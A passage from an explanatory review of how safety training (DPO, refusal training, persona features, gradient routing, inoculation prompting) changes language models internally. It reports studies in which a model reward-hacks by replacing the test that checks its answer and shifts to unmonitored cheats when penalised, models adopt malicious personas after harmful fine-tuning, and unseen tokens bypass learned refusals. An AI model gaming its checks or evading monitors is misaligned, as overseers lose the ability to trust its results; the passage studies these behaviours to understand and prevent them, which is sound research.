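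Testing all the neurons is fairer, and the pattern then almost disappears. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved in the direction that lowers toxicity, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random shifts. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models, and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as "largely random". Even a slight imbalance can add up over GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons, and a correlation pooled over all layers might miss a pattern confined to the later ones, where the reduction was largest. Still, DPO seems to produce many shifts in both directions, with a small net movement away from toxicity, rather than adjust each neuron according to its orientation. Yang and colleagues' preprint referred to shifts across all MLP neurons, but the abstract of the version published at the EMNLP conference in November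 2025 attributes the effect to shifts across "a majority of MLP neurons".

Activation editing shifts every selected neuron away from toxicity, while DPO shifts nearly half of all neurons toward it, so the success of editing is evidence about steering more than about training. Larger edits also don't always reduce toxicity more. In all four models, changing half of the neurons by 5% left more toxicity than changing 55% of them by 1%. In Mistral, the toxicity scores were 0.264 for the 5% change and 0.125 for the 1% change. The larger edit should have worked better if only movement along the probe mattered.

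Neither version of the study includes a matched random control. Such a control would draw a random direction, divide the neurons by whether DPO raised or lowered their projection onto it, and patch each half. If the toxicity probe's direction is special, the two halves should reduce toxicity by similar amounts. If one half reproduced most of DPO's effect, the four groups would matter much less. The editing experiment needs the same control, with the signs of its 1% changes taken from a random direction. Without it, general disturbance might explain part of the reduction in toxicity.

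When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity, toxicity scores rose to 0.853 in GPT-2, 0.536 in Llama, 0.686 in Gemma and 0.611 in Mistral. Log perplexity nearly doubled in GPT-2, so the patch may have damaged that model, but it hardly changed in Gemma and Mistral. Patching the other half of the neurons lowered toxicity, and general disturbance is unlikely to have opposite effects for the two halves. The sign of a neuron's push along the probe therefore predicts its effect on the output. It is still unknown whether a related direction, such as one for slang or negative sentiment, would predict that effect equally well, and how much of DPO's total movement lies along the probe.

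Using a single probe is a further simplification. For GPT-2, Yang and colleagues also derived three perpendicular directions from the most toxic value vectors. One promotes strong obscenities, one milder insults and one sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors align positively with at least one of these directions and negatively with another. This is almost exactly the 75% expected by chance, which is how often three coin tosses don't all land the same way. Most neurons therefore don't align consistently with or against toxicity as a whole, and which of the four groups they fall into depends on the direction the researchers use.

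### Why the DPO loss resembles steering

The second argument starts from the training objective and does not involve neurons. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO in effect learns a steering vector. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) give the full derivation in *MetaSteer* and explain where it stops being exact.

Consider a prompt x and two candidates for the very next token, a preferred token y⁺ and a rejected token y⁻. Let h be the final hidden state, the vector that the model converts into probabilities. The model gives each possible token y an output vector e(y) and a score h · e(y). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

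π(y|x) = exp(h · e(y)) / Z

The denominator Z is the sum of exp(h · e(y)) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y|x) = h · e(y) − log Z

Both candidates follow the same prompt, so they share the same h and the same Z. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels log Z:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · e(y⁺) − h · e(y⁻) = h · d, where d = e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)

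The gap between the two log-probabilities is thus linear in the hidden state h. Moving h along d increases the preferred token's log-probability relative to the rejected token's, and moving h at right angles to d does not change the gap.

The DPO loss depends on how far this gap exceeds the corresponding gap c in the frozen reference model. For a one-token response it is

L = −log σ(β(h · d − c))

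and its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

∇L = −β σ(−β(h · d − c)) d

The coefficient of d is always negative, so training pushes h towards the preferred token's output vector and away from the rejected token's. When training begins, h · d equals c and the push is (β/2)d. Yang and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which makes this initial push 0.05d. The push shrinks as h · d grows, but its direction stays the same.

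Suppose the preferred token is "person" and the rejected one is an insult. For this one pair, DPO closely resembles steering, because its gradient always pushes the hidden state along the same vector, d, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, whatever the prompt was.

### When many pushes add up to one direction

DPO trains on thousands of pairs, and each pair of tokens has its own d. The derivation doesn't imply that these vectors point the same way. Suppose two pairs give d = (1, 2) and d = (1, −2). When they are added, the shared part accumulates and the rest cancels, leaving (2, 0). If the second vector were (−1, −2) instead, the sum would be zero. A data set in which every rejected response is abusive may well have a large shared part. Pairs that differ in accuracy, length or formatting could have much less in common. Raina and colleagues accept that the updates occupy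 only a few dimensions if the difference vectors cluster around a few attributes.

Responses also contain more than one token, and Jafari and colleagues point out that the identity holds exactly only at the first position where the preferred and rejected responses differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, with different hidden states and different values of Z, so the logarithms of Z no longer cancel. For a later token y in the preferred response, the push on the hidden state at that position is proportional to e(y) minus the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives those tokens there. That average changes with the context, so the direction of the push does too.

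A further complication is that training changes weights, and hidden states move only as a result. Write J(x) for the matrix that gives the rate at which each number in h changes with each weight, on prompt x. A small gradient step on prompt x, with step size η, changes the hidden state on another prompt x′ by approximately

Δh(x′) = −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ ∇L(x)

The product of the two matrices can stretch and rotate the push, so the hidden state moves along d on every prompt only if this product acts much like multiplication by a positive number. The DPO loss does not ensure this. For there to be one common direction, the difference vectors must therefore be similar, later tokens must push in a compatible way, and the weights must pass the push on without much rotation. Measurements are needed to determine whether a trained model meets these conditions.

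Raina and colleagues measured this shift in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on two general collections of conversations. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the trained model's. They then averaged these shifts and compared each one with the average. The cosine similarities were mostly in the high 0.9s, so training had moved the hidden state in nearly the same direction for almost every prompt. Adding the average shift to the original model made its answers more like those of the trained model, and subtracting it from the trained model nearly restored the original behaviour.

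This is strong evidence of a common shift in that model. The subtraction adds less evidence than it seems to, because the final hidden state completely determines the probabilities for the next token. If fine-tuning moved every prompt's final hidden state by almost the same vector, removing that vector must bring back roughly the old output. The result also doesn't show what the shift represents. Training produced the average shift, but its direction may not match a direction for toxicity or safety. The result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' disorderly neurons, since thousands of shifts that look random individually can still add up to a consistent movement of the residual stream.

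*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for image-generation models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. In six such models, steering vectors alone recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement in reward. On one benchmark, steering solved 91.4% of the cases that only the fine-tuned model had previously solved. The fine-tuned model itself solved 93.3% of those cases when it started from different random noise. Image models differ from language models in architecture and training, but the result shows that adding a few vectors can nearly match the effect of fine-tuning.

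In language models, the match seems to vary with the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) relates a vector's success to how well the differences between individual pairs of examples align with it. When different pairs give different directions for the same behaviour, their average approximates none of them well. Jafari and colleagues trained adapters on the attention layers with the DPO objective and compared the resulting shifts with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts in six models. The two matched more closely for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. Avoiding obscenities is plausibly closer to a broad change, since it affects word choice in much the same way everywhere, but avoiding a subtler fault such as flattery might not be.

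In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that one fixed vector captures preference training in general. They froze two Gemma models and trained a small adapter that strengthens or weakens different interpretable features of the activations depending on the input. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Fixed steering vectors could not lower the preference loss as far as this adapter did.

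The adapter relied more on features for style and formatting than on features for ethics, safety and honesty. In the 2-billion-parameter model, training reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.58. When Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to the ethics, safety and honesty features, the loss rose only to 2.63. When they switched off its changes to the style and formatting features, the loss rose to 5.12. The adapter is only a stand-in for full fine-tuning, but a shift common to all prompts after training on such general data could be mostly a change in presentation.

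Yang and colleagues' preference pairs avoid this problem because the two responses in each pair differ mainly in toxicity. However, the pairs follow Lee and colleagues' method, which uses a toxicity probe to shape the rejected responses, and this may have built a directional contrast into the data.

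## The view that fine-tuning sends unsafe inputs to a different response

In the toxicity experiments, the preferred and rejected responses were both continuations of the same sentence. Developers who train a chatbot to be safe usually want a different kind of response to a dangerous request, such as a refusal. On a third account, training may therefore strengthen a competing response and teach the model when to give it, without weakening whatever would have produced the harmful answer. Refusal is the best-studied competing response, and another is answering as the helpful character that chatbots adopt by default.

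### A separate path for unsafe inputs

This view goes back to a 2024 study of safety training by Jain and colleagues. They started from the fact that no single word makes a request unsafe. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

They built an artificial language with the same property. Each input has two task tokens, which correspond to "design", and 15 to 25 text tokens, which correspond to "a bomb". Each task token represents a code that replaces every text token with another, and the correct answer is the text after both codes have been applied. A probabilistic grammar generates the text tokens in two families. Of the ten task tokens used in safety training, eight are safe and two are unsafe with one family, while two are safe and eight are unsafe with the other. The model therefore has to use both the task and the text to distinguish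 safe inputs from unsafe ones.

Jain and colleagues first taught a transformer with about three million parameters to follow these instructions. They then trained it to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which stood for a refusal, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which rewards the good response and penalises the bad one). Every version reached at least 99.6% accuracy on unsafe inputs and 98.6% on safe ones.

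To see whether the model separated the two kinds of input internally, they computed a score for each input at each layer:

τ = distance to the mean unsafe activation − distance to the mean safe activation

The score is positive when an input lies closer to the safe mean. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and the gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. Some separation is unsurprising, because the measurement covers the output tokens, and writing null tokens is a different task from carrying out a code. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed similar clusters, but these models differ from their base models in much more than safety training.

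The weights gave more informative evidence. Jain and colleagues took the first weight matrix of an MLP layer and subtracted its values before safety training from its values afterwards, which gave the change ΔW. They describe the effect of this change in terms of a null space. An invented matrix that acts on pairs of numbers shows what they mean:

W(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, 0)

The matrix maps (1, −1) and all its multiples to (0, 0), and these vectors make up its null space. The second number of its output is always zero, so it can't produce anything along the direction (0, 1). That direction is the null space of the transposed matrix, in which rows and columns change places. Now suppose that safety training adds this change:

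ΔW(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₁ − x₂)

Safe input (2, 2): output (4, 0) before training and (4, 0) after

Unsafe input (3, 1): output (4, 0) before training and (4, 2) after

Before fine-tuning, the matrix gave the safe and unsafe inputs the same output. Fine-tuning leaves the safe input's output unchanged and adds a second component to the unsafe input's output, which later layers can use to trigger a refusal.

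Jain and colleagues found both features of this example in their trained models. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce, and ΔW acted strongly on unsafe inputs but hardly at all on safe ones. Their measurements show that the old matrix still contributes what it did before, like the 4 in the example, and that ΔW adds something new to it. They summarise this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, a phrase that may wrongly suggest that the old weights stop processing those inputs.

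The size of the null-space effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of 768 dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside that span. The finding therefore depends on the comparison with a model further trained on ordinary instructions, whose weight change lay less in the null space.

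Jain and colleagues also tested the change directly by scaling it, using the weights W + αΔW with different values of α. Larger values pushed the clusters further apart. Values above 1, which exaggerate the change from training, made the supervised model more resistant to attacks and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

The best evidence that the old ability survived comes from unsafe inputs that bypass the new mechanism. Two task tokens never appeared in safety training, although each stood for the same code as a token that did. The DPO models carried out the instructions in unsafe inputs containing one of these tokens with 94% to 96% accuracy. The activations of successful attacks resembled those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. Safety training had trained the models to give a different answer to inputs they classified as unsafe.

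### Refusal before safety training

If safety training strengthens a competing response, that response might already exist in models without such training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. On one set of harmful questions, Llama-3-8B refused 48.0%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%.

They then searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small group of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the others. They froze the weights and learned a mask that assigned each neuron to the circuit or to the remainder. The search rewarded a circuit that reproduced refusals and a remainder that reproduced harmful answers, and it penalised large circuits. Each circuit contained less than 1% of its model's parameters. Each model refused every harmful question when only the circuit's MLP neurons were active,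 and none when only the remaining MLP neurons were active.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The search used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored equally well, and the test used 50 prompts, according to an appendix. Deleting the circuit from an otherwise intact model is a better test, because it can be compared with deleting an equal number of random neurons. The table shows the percentage of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, that each model complied with.

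| Model | Intact | Circuit deleted | Random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.43 | 91.19 | 49.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.70 | 88.68 | 64.15 |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 42.14 | 88.05 | 35.22 |

Random deletion did not produce the effect in Llama or Mistral, but in Qwen it produced more than half of the increase, so much of the damage there may have come from disturbing the model in general. It is unclear how typical these results are, because Yu and colleagues used one random set per model. The Mistral model had also already had some fine-tuning, so only the Llama result is clean evidence of a specific refusal mechanism in a base model.

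Even Llama evidently has several ways to refuse rather than a single refusal circuit. In independent searches on the same version of the model, Yu and colleagues found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26, measured as the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number that belong to either. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.004, so the circuits do have some machinery in common.

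To track refusal through safety training, they repeated the search at 20 successive checkpoints of Llama, starting each time from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the beginning of training to 0.78 at the end. The base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with those found several checkpoints later. These results are consistent with gradual change, but they depend heavily on the search method. Starting from the previous circuit makes neighbouring circuits more likely to overlap. Many circuits are also adequate, so the search can drift from one to another even if the model hardly changes.

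Yu and colleagues also tested whether the existing circuit is a good place for safety training to act. They confined the training updates to the circuit or to an equal number of random neurons, and averaged the results over four runs. Llama complied with about 50% of HarmBench requests before training, 5.5% after circuit training and 20.3% after random-neuron training. The corresponding figures after training were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral. Training the circuit worked better in every model, but training random neurons still achieved between 60% and 80% of the same reduction. Safety training can therefore use existing refusal mechanisms but does not depend on that particular circuit.

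### How concentrated refusal becomes

The number of components that carry refusal after training depends on both the training method and the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and the preference-training method ORPO.

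They replaced each component's activations on a harmful prompt with its activations on a harmless one. An effect of 1 means that the swap fully produces the response to the harmless prompt, and a negative effect means that the component had been working against refusal. In Llama, one attention head had the strongest effect after supervised fine-tuning (−0.33). When reasoning was added, one MLP layer had the strongest effect (0.90), while ORPO spread the effects over several MLP layers. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47, while reasoning produced an uneven pattern. Qwen relied mostly on MLP layers with every method.

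When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components changed considerably for the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO (rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39) but very little for the version trained with reasoning (0.93). ORPO also used a smaller data set, so the training objective alone does not explain its results. Still, the variety of patterns is a reason not to expect one compact "refusal module" in every safe model.

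The account predicts that fine-tuning will make models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and Nguyen and colleagues also tested this, using 250 such requests. Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 6.0% to 59.6% in Llama, from 0.4% to 36.0% in Gemma and from 17.2% to 62.4% in Qwen. When the training data included reasoning, Gemma refused only 0.8%. Safety training therefore often produces a broad trigger for refusal, but better training data can narrow it.

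In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give evidence against a clean separation. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and took the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights. If these directions were specific to safety, further training on harmful data should move the weights along them more than training on mathematics does. They found no such difference. They then trained the models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples. Removing the part of the weight change that lay along the alignment directions reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

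Ponkshe and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the activations and found that those for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for harmless prompts. This need not contradict the clusters that Jain and colleagues found, because two groups of points can span the same plane while sitting in different parts of it. The results on weights are harder to reconcile with a change that acts only on unsafe inputs. The small artificial model may have learned to separate safe and unsafe inputs more cleanly than language models do, since its unsafe inputs all called for the same null response.

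### The helpful assistant as a competitor

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test this view in the opposite direction. If good behaviour depends on a competing response, harmful training should weaken that response, and restoring the response should bring the good behaviour back even if the model keeps what it learned from that training.

Researchers have run this test with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction, and its activation measures how strongly it is present. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after harmful training. They identified a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controls the resulting misalignment, and found that a few hundred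 harmless training examples were enough to restore alignment.

That result supports the directional account, since the unwanted behaviour varies with the strength of one feature. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features that training on bad advice had weakened most. Adding some of them back to the activations made misaligned models behave well again. The feature that had weakened most was also the most effective, and adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and strengthening it makes answers clearer, more neutral and more practical.

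This feature's role is easier to interpret than some others'. Many of the ten most effective features concern advice or answering questions, but one responds to sad news and another to legal and financial jargon. Perhaps restoring any sober, formal style discourages malicious answers. The added vectors were also large, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector, so their success doesn't show that the models normally rely on these features as much.

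In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the approach with four open models from three families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, then compared the two copies' features to exclude changes that came only from training on medicine or law. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment.

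Strengthening a single weakened feature greatly reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

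For Llama, this is a drop from 55 misaligned answers out of 240 to 4. The effect usually carried over to models trained on bad legal advice, but less reliably to those trained on bad security advice. Vetter and colleagues picked these features from about 30 candidates per model, so the figures are best cases.

Weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations in Gemma 2 also reduced misalignment, to close to 1% in all three fields. Either restoring the assistant or suppressing the malicious character can therefore be enough.

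Vetter and colleagues steered well-behaved models with 50 random features from among those that had shifted most, and this almost never produced coherent misalignment. They didn't run the same control when they corrected misaligned models by restoring a feature, so it's unclear whether that particular feature matters. A malicious character acquired through brief training might be fragile, and steering with a random feature at the same strength might also disrupt it.

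### Two competitors or one scale

A model's outputs can't show whether training has weakened the unwanted response or strengthened a competitor. Suppose the model chooses between a refusal with score r and a harmful answer with score u:

P(harmful answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(r − u))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Either raising r by 3 or lowering u by 3 reduces it to 4.7%. The DPO loss can likewise be reduced equally by raising one response's score or lowering the other's, since it depends on the gap between them.

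Measurements of activations can also mislead. Let a be the assistant direction and m the misalignment direction, both of length one, with a cosine similarity of −0.5. If training adds 4a to the stream, the component along m changes by 4 × (−0.5) = −2. Researchers who measured only the component along m would report that training had suppressed misalignment, although it had only strengthened the assistant direction. For the anti-toxic neurons in the DPO experiments, which by definition point against the toxicity direction, strengthening the neurons' direction and suppressing toxicity describe the same change.

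There is evidence that the assistant direction differs from the reverse of the misalignment direction. If the two were the same, weakening assistant features in a normal model should make it malicious as readily as strengthening them restores good behaviour in a misaligned one. OpenAI found that weakening many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment, whereas strengthening the misaligned persona features caused misalignment and weakening them reduced it. OpenAI describes the misaligned features as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

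Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide further evidence from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play up to 275 characters and defined an axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean activation across the characters. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant on this axis, although the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a character is from the default assistant more than how evil it is. Leaving the assistant's region makes harmful answers possible, and the character the model adopts instead affects how likely they are.

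Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask the model to play a dangerous character. Refusals rose only slightly, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, one extremist character suggested a boycott instead of vandalism. The competing response can therefore be a whole way of answering that includes more than refusal. Like refusal, it comes partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along the axis, the models more often completed descriptions of themselves by saying they were therapists, consultants or other helpful people.

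Both changes could also be symptoms of broader damage. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training shifts the assistant towards a darker character and also blurs the distinctions among all the characters a model can play. If so, restoring one feature might hide the damage without repairing it.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by strengthening only the part of the assistant direction that lies at right angles to the misalignment direction:

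a − (a · m)m

In the example, this vector is a + 0.5m, and adding it doesn't change the component along m at that layer. If misaligned models still recovered, the assistant would be a competitor in its own right. If they didn't, strengthening the assistant would work by lowering misalignment, and the directional account would be enough. Later layers could still convert the added vector into a shift along m, so researchers would have to hold that component fixed in those layers too.

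For now, the different-response account is most convincing for refusal, where the model gives another answer but still shows its old ability on inputs it fails to recognise as unsafe. The account fits the GPT-2 experiments less well, because the model had no refusal behaviour for training to strengthen. For emergent misalignment, the feature studies found that the unwanted character grows stronger as the assistant character grows weaker, and that reversing either change can restore good behaviour.

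## The view that something added during training absorbs the unwanted lesson

Absorption mainly explains how a model can be kept from learning an unwanted trait, whereas refusal and the assistant persona compete with behaviour the model can already produce. Something present only during training supplies the trait, so the weights that stay in the model have less of it to learn.

### Gradient routing

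Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "absorption" in *Gradient Routing*, which presents a method for choosing which part of a network learns from which examples. The method multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where a 0 blocks an update and a 1 lets it through. The mask affects only the updates, so the whole network still helps to compute the answer.

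In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter transformer and confined what it learned from the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in its middle layers. That dimension came to represent related words too. The tokens most closely aligned with it included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had not applied this restriction to those words.

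They then used the method to remove an ability. They added extra neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories while routing selected words in stories about forests to the new neurons, then deleted those neurons. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, the method reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

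Cloud and colleagues give the same explanation for both results. The routed examples create features in the chosen region, and those features also help to predict related examples that weren't routed. Because the model then makes fewer errors on these related examples, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features.

A comparison with another design supports the second step. In that design, labelled forest stories have their own expert module, which is inactive on all other text. Unlabelled forest stories therefore trained the general module, and deleting the forest expert removed the ability only when every forest story had a label. A component seems to absorb a lesson only if it is active while the model trains on that lesson.

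Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to fine-tuning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat in three ways. An automated monitor detected only one of them, in which the model replaced the test that checked its answer. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned another kind and used it in about 26% of attempts.

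The researchers then gave the model two adapters. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the "forget" adapter, while other attempts updated both. With both attached, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the forget adapter cut this almost to zero. When they trained the same adapters without this routing and deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so having spare parameters to delete was not enough. The kinds of cheating that the monitor didn't recognise never became common in the routed run, so it doesn't show whether the forget adapter would have absorbed them. In six simpler environments, flagging some forms of cheating also suppressed the others, as absorption predicts.

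### Three ways to supply a trait

In gradient routing, the removable part of the model learns the trait during training. Three later methods instead supply the trait from the start, using a component that training doesn't change.

Groups led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers published the first of these, inoculation prompting, in October 2025, in two papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait and add it to the training prompts, leaving the responses unchanged. After fine-tuning, they use the model without the instruction. To prevent cheating on programming tasks, for example, Wichers and colleagues told the model during training that its code should pass only the test it had been shown. Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

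In a summary of their paper, Wichers and colleagues explain the effect in terms of optimisation pressure. If the instruction alone makes the model cheat, the model can match the training data without learning to cheat.

The second method, preventative steering, comes from the 2025 work by Chen and colleagues that introduced the recipe for persona vectors. During training, developers add a trait's vector v to the residual stream at one layer, for every token:

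h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses a small piece of code called a forward hook to add the vector as the layer runs. When α is zero, the procedure is ordinary fine-tuning. Riché and colleagues describe the vector as a constant "dose" of the trait, which relieves the pressure to move the weights in that direction.

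Their own method, the inoculation adapter, supplies the unwanted trait through weights. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only that trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the task data, which show wanted and unwanted traits together. Afterwards they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The first adapter's training examples can cover a different subject from the task data. To protect a model that was learning from reckless advice about extreme sports, they trained the inoculation adapter on general conversations with malicious answers.

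### A linear model of absorption

A model with no non-linear parts makes the predictions of this explanation precise. Suppose that the training data call for a change u in the model's activations, the attached object adds a, and the weights learn to add w. With a squared-error loss,

L = ½|w + a − u|²

The gradient with respect to w is w + a − u, so training stops when

w = u − a

Removing the object leaves the model with w alone. If u consists only of the unwanted trait, the results are:

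| Added during training | What the weights learn | Trait after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | u | All of it |
| 0.5u | 0.5u | Half |
| u | 0 | None |
| 2u | −u | Its opposite, at full strength |
| −0.5u | 1.5u | One and a half times as much |
| b, at right angles to u | u − b | All of it, with an unrelated change of −b |

Adding u prevents the model from learning the trait by removing the error from the start. Deleting the direction of u from the forward pass also prevents the model from learning it, because changes to w along u no longer affect the output and the gradient along u is therefore zero. But the error remains, so the loss can't fall below ½|u|².

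Real data usually teach several things at once. If the data would teach u = s + c, where s is Spanish and c is capital letters, adding s during training leaves only c for the weights to learn. The weights learn the wanted trait in full only if whatever is added supplies none of it. Suppose the data would teach one unit each of playfulness, which is unwanted, and empathy, which is wanted. If a prompt asking for playful answers supplies 1 unit of playfulness and 0.6 of empathy, the weights learn no playfulness and only 0.4 units of empathy.

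This model may also explain why preventative steering could reduce an "evil" trait that was already present, while a rotating set of inoculation prompts could not. If the language model already matches the data, u is zero and the weights learn −a. A steering vector always adds its full amount, so training subtracts that amount. But prompting an already evil model to be evil changes little, so a is close to zero. Grant and colleagues likewise found that a strong enough vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to match the data, and training shifts the weights in the opposite direction.

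Wichers and colleagues sketch nearly the same theory in terms of observed behaviour:

change in trait = k × (level in the data − level the prompt elicits before training)

The change is measured without the prompt, and k is the share of what the model learns with the prompt that carries over to ordinary use. When k is 1, this is equivalent to w = u − a.

They tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini, using responses written to be both playful and brief or both empathetic and playful. Across 32 combinations of data, prompt and measured trait, k was consistently close to 1 and slightly lower for large effects. Some results matched the table's less obvious rows. Training pushed a trait below its starting level when the prompt elicited more of it than the data showed, and could increase a trait more than usual when the prompt lowered it. When the prompt inoculated against brevity, the model still learned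 almost as much playfulness, but inoculating against playfulness also prevented it from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt for playfulness had already elicited both traits.

These are good results for such a simple theory, although GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the training responses and scored the traits. A k close to 1 also means that the model didn't keep much of what it learned for prompts that contained the inoculation.

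Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extend the subtraction to training with a reward. If training maximises a reward r while penalising drift from the original model π₀, the best possible model satisfies

log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + a constant for each prompt

If the reward is a sum of separate terms, such as one for accuracy and one for overconfidence, developers can try to cancel the overconfidence term. They can use a prompt or a vector to supply the trait during training, subtract a score for it from the reward, or filter it out of the data. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the trait. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by adding traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality to 5% of the training data. All the interventions could reduce the traits, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread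 through a whole response.

The sum assumes that the traits are independent, but playfulness and empathy are not. The argument also does not fully apply to DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt that makes the training responses more likely lowers the loss directly. In DPO, if both the model and its frozen reference copy receive the inoculation prompt, the loss starts at log 2 no matter how strongly the prompt elicits the trait.

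### What could make an unrelated object work

Non-specific absorption is impossible in the linear model. An added vector b at right angles to u leaves the whole trait to be learned, however large b is. It doesn't slow the learning either, because the gradient along u doesn't depend on b. A random vector as long as u is nearly at right angles to it, so it typically changes the learned trait by only about 2%, and is as likely to increase the trait as to reduce it.

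If a large unrelated vector protects a real network, the cause must be something the linear model leaves out. One possible cause is saturation, in which the vector pushes neurons into a range where their outputs hardly respond to their inputs, shrinking the gradients that pass through them. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a very large vector makes everything else in the stream relatively small.

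Another explanation is that a small adapter may not have the capacity to learn both u and −b. Suppose w can't be longer than u. The best available solution then contains 71% of the trait if b is as long as u, but only 32% if b is three times as long.

A large object could also damage the model's predictions so badly that most of the training goes into repairing them. The run might then end before the model has learned much of the trait or anything else.

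The last possibility is dependence on context. The linear model adds the same w to every input, but a real layer's contribution depends on what it receives. Let the learned change be Wx, where W is a matrix that starts at zero and x is the ordinary input. If an object b at right angles to x is present throughout training, the matrix learns to produce u from x + b. After the object has gone, the output is

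Wx = u |x|² / (|x|² + |b|²)

If b is as long as x, the model shows the trait at half strength without the object and at full strength when the object is added back. This result holds even if b does not represent the trait. The object weakens the trait at test time only because it made the training inputs different from the test inputs.

### Evidence from inoculation prompts

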